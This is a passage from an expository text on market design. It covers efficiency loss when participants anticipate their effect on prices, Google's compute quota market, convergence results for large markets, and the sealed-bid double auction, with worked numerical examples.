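Nash social welfare, the product of the buyers' utilities, is a better benchmark when budgets are fixed. It is usually reported as a geometric mean, weighted by budget if budgets differ. Doubling one buyer's utility changes Nash social welfare by the same factor whatever scale that buyer uses, so the benchmark doesn't require assuming that all buyers value the whole market equally. With linear utilities, the competitive equilibrium of a Fisher market maximizes Nash social welfare.

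The computer scientist Simina Brânzei and co-authors have studied both benchmarks. For the sum of utilities in Fisher markets, their bounds on the price of anarchy grow with the number of buyers. For Nash social welfare they obtain a bound of 2 however many buyers there are. Under the proportional-share rule, a short argument shows why:

1. Take any Nash equilibrium, and let S be what a buyer's bundle in the best allocation would cost at the equilibrium prices. The buyer's budget is B.
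2. The buyer could spend its budget on the goods in that bundle, in proportion to their cost. Its own bids would raise the prices, but it would still get at least a fraction B/(B + S) of the bundle.
3. Since switching does not pay at an equilibrium, the buyer already has at least this fraction of its utility in the best allocation. Its utility there is therefore at most 1 + S/B times what it has now.
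4. All the best bundles together cost as much as all the goods, which is the sum of the budgets. The factors 1 + S/B therefore average exactly 2 when each buyer counts in proportion to its budget.
5. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the best allocation has at most twice the Nash social welfare of the equilibrium.

The equilibrium for the specialists and generalists reaches the maximum on this measure. In the lopsided equilibrium, the best allocation scores 1.40 times as high as the equilibrium, compared with 1.32 times for the sum of utilities. Because price-takers with linear utility would reach the benchmark exactly, any shortfall comes from participants anticipating prices.

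### A market for computing quotas

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses a market of this kind to allocate several hundred thousand of the chips it uses to train machine-learning models. Teams receive an income in credits, and software bids for them. The market sets a new price for each type of chip about once a minute. Each team gets its bid divided by the price, up to the number of chips it asked for. Apart from this cap, it is the proportional-share rule.

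Sivan and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the market is Pareto efficient. They use the proof of the first welfare theorem, which relies on what they call the common "large market" assumption that no single team can significantly affect prices, so all teams act as price-takers. They also assume that teams can estimate future prices. Their result therefore doesn't bound the efficiency loss when a team anticipates its own effect on prices.

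The price-taking assumption is safer when each team has a small share of the bids. The simplified model is a Fisher market in which each team has a fixed budget of credits to spend over many rounds, and the goods are the chips available in each round. A team with 1% of the bids in a round has almost no effect on the price, but a team with half the bids could gain by moving credits to other rounds, much as the bakery moved money from wheat to barley.

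Google's engineers considered a separate market for each type of chip at each location, but their analysis showed that such markets would be thin and their prices very volatile. They instead combined all locations into one market per chip type and accepted that in about 10% of cases a team gets a quota but finds too few chips where it needs them.

Average use of a popular chip was higher in the market (93%) than in a comparable pool with fixed allocations (75%). This comparison doesn't show how much value teams would lose by anticipating prices, because the fixed pool has no prices and the figures measure how many chips are in use, not the value of the work they do.

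In the following table, the last column gives the outcome when everybody takes prices as given.

| Setting | Benchmark | What a Nash equilibrium keeps | Do price-takers reach the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly mechanism, two linear users | Total value in money | At least 83% | Yes |
| Kelly mechanism, any number of users from two upwards | Total value in money | At least 75% | Yes |
| Network with a separate bid for each link | Total value in money | At least 75% | Yes |
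| Elastic supply with convex marginal cost | Total value minus cost | At least 66% | Yes |
| Users name quantities, straight-line marginal cost | Total value minus cost | At least 67% | Yes |
| One number per user, different prices for different users | Total value in money | 100% at an efficient equilibrium, which always exists | No common price |
| Proportional-share rule, two users with equal fixed budgets | Sum of utilities, each scaled to 1 | At least 75% | Not always |
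| Proportional-share rule, m users with equal fixed budgets | Sum of utilities, each scaled to 1 | In the worst case, a fraction of order 1/√m | Not always |
| Proportional-share rule, fixed budgets | Nash social welfare | At least 50% | Yes, with linear utility |
| Google's quota market, simplified model | Pareto efficiency | No bound, since the theorem assumes price-taking | Yes |

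## How the loss shrinks as participants become small

The guarantees for the Kelly mechanism and the proportional-share rule cover the worst case for any number of participants, so they are the same for two million participants as for two. But most markets lose less efficiency as their participants become smaller, and the rate is easy to calculate for the bakery and the brewery.

### Copying the market

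Suppose the market now has k bakeries and k breweries instead of one of each. Each buyer still has 50,000 euros, and there is k times as much barley and wheat. Honest buyers would again put 25% of their budgets on the crop they want less and get what they got before.

Let a be the fraction of its budget that each buyer puts on the crop it wants less. The distortions still cancel in the prices, so a bakery gets a share a/k of the barley and (1 − a)/k of the wheat. A buyer who anticipates prices spends in proportion to weight × (1 − share), which here means

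a / (1 − a) = (1/4 × (1 − a/k)) / (3/4 × (1 − (1 − a)/k))

and simplifies to

2a² + (4k − 2)a − k = 0

| Buyers of each kind (k) | Budget share on the less wanted crop | Utility loss when everybody misreports | Gain for one buyer who misreports while the rest are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 3.0% | 3.8%, worth €1,900 |
| 2 | 30.3% | 0.7% | 0.7%, worth €340 |
| 5 | 27.0% | 0.1% | 0.1%, worth €49 |
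| 10 | 26.0% | 0.02% | 0.02%, worth €12 |
| 100 | 25.1% | 0.0002% | 0.0002%, worth €0.12 |

Each euro figure is the extra budget an honest buyer would need to gain as much as it could by misreporting. With ten buyers of each kind, that gain is so small that a bakery would hardly find it worth paying someone for an hour to work out its most profitable misreport.

The misreport shrinks in proportion to 1/k because the bakery discounts each crop by its share of that crop, and both shares are proportional to 1/k. Rewriting the equation as a − 1/4 = a(1 − a)/(2k) shows that the excess over the honest 25% is about 0.09/k.

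The loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/k², because it equals the number of misplaced euros times the average value lost on each, and both are proportional to 1/k. The value lost per euro shrinks with the number of misplaced euros because a euro is worth the same on either crop at the honest split, and the gap between the two grows gradually as the bakery moves money. Doubling the number of buyers therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter.

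With linear values, the gap between participants' marginal values does not open gradually, so the loss can shrink more slowly. Suppose the Kelly mechanism divides 30k units of capacity among k video services that value a unit at 6 euros and k backup services that value it at 3. With k = 1, the loss is a sixth. With k = 2, it is zero, because competition between the two video services raises the price to 3 euros and the backup services drop out. If the backup services valued a unit at 5 euros, the loss would be 7.6% with k = 1 and reach zero only at k = 6.

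For each k, the loss is largest at a particular value for the backup services. With ten copies, that value is about 5.70 euros and the loss is 1.3%. In general, the worst loss for two such groups is about 1/(8k). About a quarter of the capacity goes to the wrong users however large k is, so the loss shrinks only because less value is lost on each of those units.

### When the incentive to misreport disappears

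The result that individual influence fades in large markets goes back to Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*. They consider people who trade goods they own, and a person who announces something other than their true competitive demand in order to move the prices. Honesty is generally not that person's best reply to what the others announce. As the number of people grows, however, the most anyone can gain by manipulating prices goes to zero under either of two conditions:

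- The economy grows by replication, as in the copied crop market.
- The growing economies approach a limiting economy at which equilibrium prices are continuous, so that a small change in what people want causes only a small change in prices.

According to *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*, Hammond, Champsaur and Laroque, and Jackson proved that competitive exchange is asymptotically strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain much by misreporting once the economy is large enough.

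Even if each person gains little by misreporting, the outcome may not be close to competitive, because many people might misreport. *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies* (Jackson and Manelli, 1994) shows that prices and allocations are nearly competitive in sufficiently large economies if people avoid demands that are dominated given their beliefs about what others will do. The result also requires certain restrictions on those beliefs.

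Johansen's *Price-Taking Behavior* (1977) comments that Postlewaite and Roberts's argument complements other justifications for price-taking and does not replace them. Johansen argued that, to show that a system of price-takers is viable, economists have to examine every kind of deviation that participants could carry out. Collusion is one example. If ten bakeries agree on a common report, and ten breweries do the same, the copied market has the same equilibrium as the market with one of each, and the loss is again 3%.

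*Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* (Córdoba and Hammond, 1998) explains why demanding exact honesty, instead of accepting a vanishing gain from lying, leads to inefficiency. It builds on a theorem by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson about rules for exchange that treat people alike, leave nobody worse off than without trade and always make honesty the best strategy. Under some further conditions, such a rule lets people trade only in proportions fixed in advance. It cannot respond to how much people want to trade, so the outcome stays inefficient even as the economy grows without limit.

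Córdoba and Hammond avoid this by giving up some of the conditions. Their mechanism divides people into two groups and calculates each group's prices from the other group's reports, so nobody can influence the prices they pay. Trades in the two groups may then not match, so one person outside both groups absorbs the difference, and small transaction fees help make this acceptable to that person. For most well-behaved limiting economies, the probability that anyone can gain by lying goes to zero as the economy grows, and everyone except the balancing person ends up close to a competitive outcome.

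### A bound for markets of a given size

These results concern a limit and leave open how large is large enough. Cole and Tao answer this for Fisher markets in terms of the number of goods, m, and largeness, L, which is total budgets divided by the largest single budget. If the goods are gross substitutes and utility scales in proportion to the bundle, the price of anarchy is at most

e^(m/L)

They also require that each buyer's demand is unique at any prices above zero, or that utilities are linear. With two goods, the bound compares as follows with the loss in the copied crop market, where L = 2k.

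| Largeness L | Bound on the price of anarchy | Largest loss consistent with the bound | Loss in the copied crop market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.72 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.02 | 2% | 0.001% |

The bound is loose for this example, and it falls only as 1/L, while the actual loss falls as 1/L². But it holds for every market that meets the conditions, however much the buyers differ.

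The proof takes four steps.

1. At a Nash equilibrium no buyer gains by switching to the truth, so each has at least the utility that an honest report would bring.
2. When a buyer switches to the truth, no price rises by more than the largest budget. An honest buyer therefore gets at least what its budget would buy if every price were higher by that amount.
3. Take the sum of all prices and add the logarithm of each buyer's best attainable utility at those prices, multiplied by its budget. Competitive prices for honest reports make this total as small as possible. Raising all m prices by the largest budget adds m times that budget to the sum of the prices, so the utility part can be lower than in the honest market by at most the same amount.
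4. Dividing by total budgets gives a fall of at most m/L in the average logarithm of utility, which corresponds to a factor of e^(m/L).

For instance, let two goods cost 50 euros each in a market with 100 euros in total, and let the largest budget be 10 euros. A buyer who switches to reporting truthfully faces prices of at most 60 euros, so it can still afford at least 83% of what it could buy at 50. The bound for this market, with L = 10, is 82%.

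Cole and Tao measure the loss against the outcome of honest reporting. They consider the largest possible sum of utilities too demanding a benchmark, because there may be no prices that lead buyers to it. The bound holds for the budget-weighted geometric mean of utilities. It also holds for the sum of utilities if each buyer's utility is scaled so that its value under honest reporting is proportional to the buyer's budget.

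The number of goods in the exponent matters because adding buyers reduces the loss only if they compete for the same goods. Suppose there are fifty regions that don't trade with each other, each with its own bakery, brewery, barley and wheat. Each of the hundred buyers has 1% of the money, so L is 100, but each region has the same equilibrium as before and still loses 3%. The market has 100 goods, so the bound is still 2.72.

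Cole and Tao also give a similar bound for buyers who follow regret-minimising rules and need not reach a Nash equilibrium. Under these rules, a buyer does nearly as well in the long run as it would have done by sticking to the best single report. If each good has a reserve, or minimum, price that is never close to zero and is at most a quarter of its honest price, the average outcome achieves at least a fraction e^(−2m/L) of the honest total, apart from an error that disappears over time.

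### Price-taking as nearly the best reply

The converse question is how much a participant loses by acting as a price-taker when everyone else does. Cheung and colleagues answer it for the proportional-share rule when buyers can keep unspent money. Suppose no buyer's budget exceeds a fraction δ of the price of any good at the competitive equilibrium, where the price is again the total spent on the good. Let β be the value a buyer gets per euro at these prices.

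If the others keep their bids fixed, a buyer who withdraws all its money from a good lowers the price by at most a fraction δ. It can therefore never get more than β/(1 − δ) per euro, and the most it can add to its profit, as a fraction of the profit from price-taking, is

βδ / ((1 − δ)(β − 1))

With δ = 1%, this fraction is 1.1% for a buyer who gets 10 euros of value per euro, 2.0% for one who gets 2 euros, and 11% for one who gets 1.10. It grows without limit as β approaches 1, because the profit in its denominator approaches zero. A bidder with plenty of money in the Kelly mechanism is in this position, because a price-taker with a linear value bids until its profit is gone. Its possible gain is still only about 1% of its budget when δ = 1%. The theorem excludes buyers whose β is slightly below 1, who would invest nothing.

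If the goods cost the same and buyers spend all their money, the largest value of δ is m/L, the exponent in Cole and Tao's bound.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn the idea into a standard for designing markets. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting honestly is best for every participant, whatever the others report. Their weaker standard requires honesty to be optimal only in the limit as the number of participants grows, and only on average over the others' reports. These reports are assumed to be independent random draws from the same distribution, and honesty must be optimal for every distribution in which each type of participant can occur.

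The standard distinguishes lying to influence the market from lying that benefits even a participant with no influence. In a uniform-price auction, where all winners pay the same price for identical units, a bidder lies only to move that price, so the incentive fades as the auction grows. In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays its own bid, so even a bidder with no influence on the market bids less than the units are worth to it. Azevedo and Budish call mechanisms like this manipulable in the large. Another example is the Boston mechanism for assigning pupils to schools, under which parents gain by ranking a less popular school high when they have little chance at the popular one. Azevedo and Budish find that every mechanism with documented evidence of serious misreporting in large markets is of this kind.

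They also prove that a mechanism meets the standard if it treats participants alike and nobody prefers another participant's outcome to their own. A participant who imitates somebody else's report can gain by getting that person's outcome or by changing the overall distribution of reports. The absence of envy rules out the first gain. The second shrinks as participants are added, just as one more coin toss is less likely to be decisive when there are already many. The chance of exactly 50 heads among 100 fair coins is about 8%, while the chance of exactly 5,000 among 10,000 is about 0.8%. With n participants, the largest possible gain from lying falls at a rate of essentially 1/√n, or 1/n^(1/4) if the absence of envy holds only after a lottery to break ties.

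These rates are much slower than the 1/k² rate in the copied crop market because they also cover markets where a single report can make the price jump. In the crop market, prices move smoothly.

Universities can assign courses by giving students equal budgets of artificial money to spend on seats at market-clearing prices. This arrangement is called competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, and for divisible goods it is a Fisher market with equal budgets. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) studies a version in which the supply of each item grows with the number of people. It proves that honesty becomes optimal as the market grows by showing that one person's effect on prices shrinks and that prices stay above some minimum. The minimum matters because a tiny price change is still large relative to a price close to zero.

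The Wharton School adopted an approximate version of this arrangement for its MBA students in 2013. The school tells them in its training slides, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)". According to Azevedo and Budish, administrators had worried about how easily students could manipulate the old system, but did not mind that the new one is only approximately strategy-proof.

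### Traders with a fixed price impact

In financial models, adding traders need not make each one's influence smaller. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization*, studies N traders who hold the same assets. With one asset, let μ be its expected return when nobody holds it, λ the fall in that return for each unit that any trader holds, and r the rate at which risk makes further units less attractive to their owner. Each trader then holds

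- μ / (r + Nλ) units if all traders take the return as given
- μ / (r + (N + 1)λ) units if all anticipate their own effect

If r and λ are equal, a single trader who anticipates its effect on the price holds a third less than a price-taker. With ten traders the difference is 8%, and with a hundred it is 1%. Noguer i Alonso proves that as the number of competing traders, N, grows, each trader's gain from anticipating its own impact falls in proportion to 1/N².

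The gain falls this fast only in absolute terms, because each trader's total payoff falls at the same rate. A trader who ignores its own impact while the others anticipate theirs loses a fraction (λ/(λ + r))² of its best attainable payoff, however many traders there are. This fraction is a quarter if r and λ are equal. It stays the same because, although more traders compete for the same return, each unit that one of them buys still moves that return by λ. If the market also became deeper, so that λ fell in proportion to 1/N, the fraction would drop from a quarter with one trader to below 1% with ten.

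Adding traders can also make adjustment less stable. Suppose price-taking traders repeatedly and simultaneously recalculate their holdings from the latest return. Their holdings settle only if Nλ is less than r, because they all overreact to the same signal. If λ is a tenth of r, the process is stable for up to nine traders. Traders who anticipate their own impact react less, so the process is stable for up to twelve. Even if a large market has an efficient equilibrium, simultaneous adjustment may therefore not reach it.

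### Where influence does not fade

The convergence results fail if one participant stays large while the others become small. Suppose a single bakery keeps half the money while the breweries multiply and share the other half. Each brewery becomes practically a price-taker, so the bakery's best reply is to spend 41.7% on barley, as it did against an honest rival. The bakery's utility is then 0.592, compared with 0.553 when it faced one strategic brewery, and the breweries are about 7% worse off than if everybody were honest. The loss measured by the geometric mean falls from 3.0% to 1.6% but no further, and L remains 2 however many breweries enter.

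In the Kelly mechanism, a crowd of small users around one large user raises the loss from 17% to 25%. *Oligopoly and Competition in Large Markets* (Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts, 1980) studies oligopoly within large markets.

Goods that buyers need in fixed proportions are another exception. Cole and Tao note that for some markets with Leontief utilities, the price of anarchy is at least the number of goods even when L is large. The earlier market for flour and yeast shows why small buyers can keep their influence. In a larger version, 400 buyers want the two in equal amounts, one wants only yeast and one wants only flour, and each has 10 euros. If everybody is honest, flour and yeast cost 2,010 euros each. If the buyer who wants only flour claims to want only yeast, yeast costs 4,020 euros and flour is free.

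A buyer with a quarter of a percent of the money has moved the price of flour by an amount equal to half of all the money in the market. Four hundred of the other buyers don't counteract the change, because they buy both goods together and care only about the sum of the two prices. So only the two remaining buyers determine the ratio of the prices.

Prices can also jump when goods are not complements, though Postlewaite and Roberts exclude such jumps by assuming continuity. Azevedo and Budish point out that in a uniform-price auction of any size, one bidder may be able to lower the price substantially by asking for less. For example, suppose a seller offers 1,000 identical units and charges the highest rejected bid. Of the bidders, 999 want one unit each and value it at 10 euros, one wants two units and values each at 10 euros, and many others value a unit at 1 euro. There are 1,001 bids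 of 10 euros, so the price is 10 euros. If the bidder who wants two units asks for only one, the price drops to 1 euro and she gains 9 euros.

She can do this only if she knows that demand exceeds supply by exactly one unit. If instead 2,000 bidders each turn up with probability one half, asking for one unit lowers the price in fewer than 2% of cases. In nearly half of all cases the price would have been 1 euro anyway, so asking for one unit loses her a second unit that would have earned her 9 euros. Reporting honestly is therefore better when participation is random, which is why Azevedo and Budish average over the others' reports.

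The bullying equilibrium depends on exact numbers in the same way. Cole and Tao describe an auction of one item in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 100 euros to one bidder and 1 euro to the other. If the low-value bidder bids 100 euros and the rival bids nothing, the low-value bidder gets the item for free. The rival could win only by paying 100 euros, so neither gains by changing its bid. The auction loses 99% of the attainable value.

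Copying the auction many times doesn't remove the loss by itself. Suppose there are a thousand items and a thousand bidders of each kind, and the price equals the highest rejected bid. If the high-value bidders bid zero, the low-value bidders can all bid 100 euros and get everything for free. But if there might be only 999 items, one of the bids of 100 euros could lose and set the price, and the winning low-value bidders would each pay 100 euros for something worth 1 euro to them. If there might be 1,001 items, a high-value bidder could get the extra one by making any positive bid.

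Cole and Tao prove that uncertain supply removes such equilibria in large auctions when the goods are gross substitutes, no bidder wants more than a fixed number of items, and expected values are bounded. Suppose there is one good and bidders value an item at up to 100 euros. The price falls from at most 100 euros towards zero as the number of items rises, so adding one item can lower it by more than 1 euro at no more than 100 levels of supply. If supply is so uncertain that any given number of items is unlikely, it will rarely be near one of these levels. At other levels, a bidder who wants one item has hardly any influence on the price. If the number of copies of each good is the number of heads in N coin tosses, with N bidders, the fraction of value lost is at most of order (log N)/√N.

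*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) criticizes large-market results of this type for giving no guarantee in small and medium-sized markets and for sometimes needing a good deal of randomness. The constants in Cole and Tao's auction theorem illustrate the first problem. Suppose each bidder wants one item, values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 euros, and supply follows the coin tosses. The theorem guarantees nothing with 10,000 bidders, about 69% of the attainable value with a million, and 95% with a hundred million. Actual losses may be far smaller, as in the copied crop market, but the theorem gives no bound on the loss in an auction with a few dozen bidders.

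## Two-sided markets with private values

Economists have much sharper results than Cole and Tao's for a market in which m sellers each have one item and m buyers each want one. These results assume private values, meaning that each trader knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to others, and that learning others' values would not change their own.

The standard trading rule for such a market is the sealed-bid double auction. Buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks at the same time, and the auctioneer picks one price at which equal numbers want to buy and sell. Suppose three buyers bid 90, 70 and 40 euros, and three sellers ask 20, 50 and 80. Any price between 50 and 70 euros clears the market, with two buyers and two sellers trading.

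If the auctioneer always picks the top of this range, the buyer who bid 70 sets the price. He could have bid 55 and paid 55 for the same item. Bidding less than the item is worth, or asking more, is called shading. It is risky because a bid below 50 would have lost him the item.

The seller who asked 50 has no reason to shade under this rule. If she asks 65, the price is still 70. If she asks 75, her ask sets the price, but she no longer sells. Sellers therefore ask what the item is worth to them. If the auctioneer instead picks the middle of the range, a seller's ask can also affect the price she receives, and both sides shade.

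### One buyer and one seller

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed the smallest such market in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). One buyer and one seller submit sealed offers, and in the case usually studied they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Let the item be worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, where v and c are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, reviews their solution, a Nash equilibrium in which

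buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

These formulas come from weighing two effects of a slightly higher bid. The seller's asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the ask lies just above the buyer's old bid b, raising the bid wins a trade worth v − b. If the ask lies anywhere between 1/4 and b, the buyer would have traded anyway and now pays more, by half the increase. The two effects balance when

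v − b = (b − 1/4) / 2

which gives the buyer's formula. The seller's follows in the same way from the highest possible bid, 3/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Suppose the item is a violin and values range from 0 to 1,200 euros, so the gap must be at least 300 euros. A buyer who values the violin at 720 euros bids 580, and an owner who values it at 480 asks 620. They don't trade, although a sale would have made them 240 euros better off in total.

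The buyer and seller miss 44% of the trades worth making but lose only 15.6% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable ones. A missed trade would have been worth 143 euros on average, compared with 600 for a completed one.

Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, prove that the auction also has many other equilibria for a class of beliefs traders may hold about each other. In laboratory tests, *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* found that behaviour broadly followed the linear formulas.

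Crawford also considers traders who are new to the game and do not reason their way to an equilibrium. Some think the other side's offer is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. They shade more than in the equilibrium and trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which happens 12.5% of the time, compared with 28% in the equilibrium. Others expect to meet a trader of the first kind. They shade less than in the equilibrium and trade 35% of the time.

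### The limit on any trading rule

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no trading rule can recover all of the missing 15.6%. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller with independent private values whose possible ranges overlap. If taking part is voluntary and no outsider contributes money, no rule has an equilibrium in which the two trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer.

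They need to consider only rules under which traders report their values honestly, because any equilibrium of any other rule has an equivalent in which traders report honestly and the rule applies the shading they would have done themselves. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the proof then depends on how much profit traders need to report honestly.

1. A buyer could always pretend that the item is worth slightly less to him. He would then trade as often, and pay as much, as a buyer with that lower value. To keep him honest, his expected profit must therefore rise with his value, at a rate equal to his chance of trading.
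2. Letting a buyer with value v trade more often thus raises the profit owed to every buyer with a higher value, and a fraction 1 − v of buyers have one. Averaged over all buyers, the profit owed is at least 1 − v for each trade.
3. By the same reasoning, sellers must earn at least c for each trade.
4. A trade creates only v − c to pay for this. On average over all trades, v − c must therefore be at least 1 − v + c, which means that the average gap between v and c must be at least 1/2.

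If the buyer and seller always traded when v exceeded c, the average gap would be only 1/3. An outsider would have to make up the difference, which for the violin averages 200 euros for every buyer and seller who meet, as much as the average gain from trade.

The best way to raise the average gap to 1/2 is to drop the trades with the smallest gaps, and dropping all those below 1/4 is just enough. The double auction does this, so no rule can do better when values are evenly spread. Crawford calls it a coincidence that the double auction matches the best rule here, since its equilibria fall short of the best rule for most other distributions.

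The theorem also assumes that a euro is worth the same to a trader regardless of their wealth or the risks they face. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse or if their wealth affects their valuations enough. They find that efficient trade is possible at levels of risk aversion in line with empirical estimates.

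### How fast shading disappears

The loss shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, study the auction in which the price is the top of the range, so only buyers shade. They prove that the gap between a buyer's value and bid is at most of order 1/m in any equilibrium where all buyers use the same bidding rule and sellers report their values truthfully.

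When values are evenly spread, the exact amount is easy to find. If a buyer's bid b sets the price, exactly m of the other offers lie below it, scattered evenly between 0 and b. Lowering the bid by a small amount δ saves the buyer δ, but with probability m × δ/b one of those offers lies in the way and he loses an item worth v − b more than he would have paid. The two effects balance when

v − b = b/m

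so the buyer bids m/(m + 1) times his value. If the item is worth 60 euros to him, he bids 40 euros with two traders on each side, 54.50 with ten and 59.40 with a hundred.

Satterthwaite and Williams compare the resulting losses with those under two other rules. One is the best rule possible under Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions, whose gains Gresik and Satterthwaite had calculated. The other fixes the price in advance at the middle of the scale and draws lots if one side has more willing traders than the other.

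| Traders on each side | Buyer's shading | Gains lost in the double auction | Gains lost under the best possible rule | Gains lost with a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 8 | 11% | 0.42% | 0.39% | 14.6% |
| 12 | 8% | 0.18% | 0.17% | 12.6% |

When the double auction grows from four traders to eight, shading roughly halves and the loss falls to about a quarter. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, prove that in any equilibrium shading is of order 1/m and the fraction of gains lost is of order 1/m². Their proof also covers prices inside the range, where both sides shade, which Satterthwaite and Williams had left as a conjecture in 1989.

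The market with 12 traders on each side shows where the square comes from. If values run from 0 to 100 euros, the price is usually near 50, and a buyer with a value near the price shades by about 4 euros. An average of only 0.5 buyers have values within 4 euros above the price. Shading therefore reduces demand by 0.5 buyers, and the resulting lower price restores half of that demand. The market loses 0.25 trades on average, each of which would have been worth about 2 euros. The loss is about 50 cents out of total gains of 288 euros.

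When the number of traders doubles, each buyer shades their bid half as much, but twice as many buyers have values within any given distance of the price. The market therefore still loses a quarter of a trade on average. The lost trades would have been worth half as much, and the total gains from trade are twice as large, so the fraction of gains lost falls to a quarter of what it was.

A fixed price is far less efficient, although it makes reporting true values everyone's best strategy. The numbers of willing buyers and sellers differ by chance, and a lottery to decide who trades is as likely to exclude people with much to gain as those with little. Rustichini (1992), a working paper with the same title as the 1994 article, puts the loss at order 1/√m for a fixed price and 1/m for a mechanism with two prices.

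Steven Williams extended the bound on shading to markets with unequal numbers of buyers and sellers, where it depends on whichever number is smaller. The bound is therefore no tighter for a thousand buyers facing two sellers than for two buyers facing two sellers.

The results also exclude an equilibrium in which nobody trades, which exists in a market of any size. If all buyers bid zero and all sellers ask for the highest possible value, no single trader can gain by making a different offer. When the price is set at the top of the range of market-clearing prices, sellers can do no better than ask for their true values, so Satterthwaite and Williams assume that they do.

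### Whether another rule converges faster

In a later paper, *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams compare trading rules by their worst cases, as computer scientists do with algorithms. For each market size, they take the largest fraction of the gains from trade that a rule loses over a range of value distributions, and ask how fast this fraction shrinks as m grows. They prove that it shrinks at least as fast in the double auction as under any other rule that gives traders reason to be honest and to take part, and that breaks even on average.

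A rule designed for a particular distribution or for a small market could still do better, so Satterthwaite and Williams compared the double auction with the best possible rule for various distributions and 2, 4 or 8 traders on each side. The double auction lost at most slightly more of the gains from trade than the best rule. As they had pointed out in 1989, the best rule also changes with the distribution of values, so its designer has to know that distribution, while a double auction needs only the bids and asks.

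All of these results assume that traders' values are independent, which is often unrealistic. A cold winter, for example, raises what every household will pay for heating oil. Martin Cripps and Jeroen Swinkels (2006), cited in *Price Discovery* by Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018), study large markets with correlated private values. They require only that each trader's value include a little randomness of its own. Traders may differ systematically from one another, and they may want several units, which gives them a further reason to shade. The fraction of gains lost still falls almost as fast as 1/m² in every equilibrium with a meaningful amount of trade.

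Correlation between traders' values also makes it possible to avoid the inefficiency in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because each trader's value then gives information about the others'. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2014), in *Optimality versus Practicality*, compare the double auction with a mechanism that achieves all the gains from trade by tying payments to what traders believe about one another. Under that mechanism, a trader may end up with a loss, and the payments may not add up to zero. The double auction avoids both problems and loses only a small part of the gains.

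### Private information about a common value

Private values become harmless in large markets partly because chance differences between people average out. Mas-Colell and Vives (1993), in *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, use this averaging to show that large economies with private information can come close to efficiency if the mechanism designer knows how characteristics are distributed in the population.

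Sometimes traders are instead uncertain about something that matters to all of them, such as how much oil lies under a field. A trader who knows something about it can move the price because their order reveals information. McLean, Peck and Postlewaite (2004), in *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies*, point out that a person who holds only a small amount of a good may then still influence its price.

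In their example, producers each make one widget, of type 1 or type 2, without knowing which of the two equally likely types consumers will need. A type 1 widget is worth 25 euros to consumers if they need type 1, and a type 2 widget is worth 10 euros if they need type 2. A widget of the type they don't need is worthless to them. Each producer receives a private signal that is right 80% of the time. Consumers have no signals, but they see how many widgets of each type are for sale and infer which type they are likely to need. Competition among consumers then drives each price to the widget's expected value.

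The outcome is efficient if every producer follows their own signal. Suppose there is only one producer, and consumers expect them to do this. When consumers see a type 1 widget, they think it 80% likely to be the one they need and pay 20 euros. For a type 2 widget, they pay 8 euros. A producer whose signal points to type 2 will therefore make type 1 anyway and earn 20 euros instead of 8. Consumers would anticipate this, so no equilibrium exists in which the producer's choice reveals the signal.

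Other producers' choices limit how far a misleading one can shift consumers' beliefs. For a producer whose signal points to type 2, the example's numbers imply these expected earnings when everybody else follows their signals:

| Number of producers | Expected earnings from following the signal | Expected earnings from making type 1 instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8.00 | €20.00 |
| 2 | €8.00 | €16.00 |
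| 4 | €8.00 | €11.00 |
| 6 | €8.00 | €8.40 |
| 7 | €8.00 | €7.60 |
| Very many | €8.00 | €5.00 |

With seven or more producers, it is an equilibrium for each producer to follow their signal, and prices reveal what the producers know. McLean and colleagues explain this by informational size, which is roughly how much one person's information can change the conclusions that others would draw from everybody else's. A single signal among many adds very little. They also note that large markets have other equilibria, in which all producers make the same type whatever their signals and consumers learn nothing.

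Adding producers helps here only because each has their own signal. Suppose instead that only one of a thousand producers has a signal, and that consumers know which widget is hers. She makes a thousandth of the supply, but her choice moves the prices as much as if she were the only producer, so she has the same reason to mislead.

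## Holding back demand in auctions of many identical units

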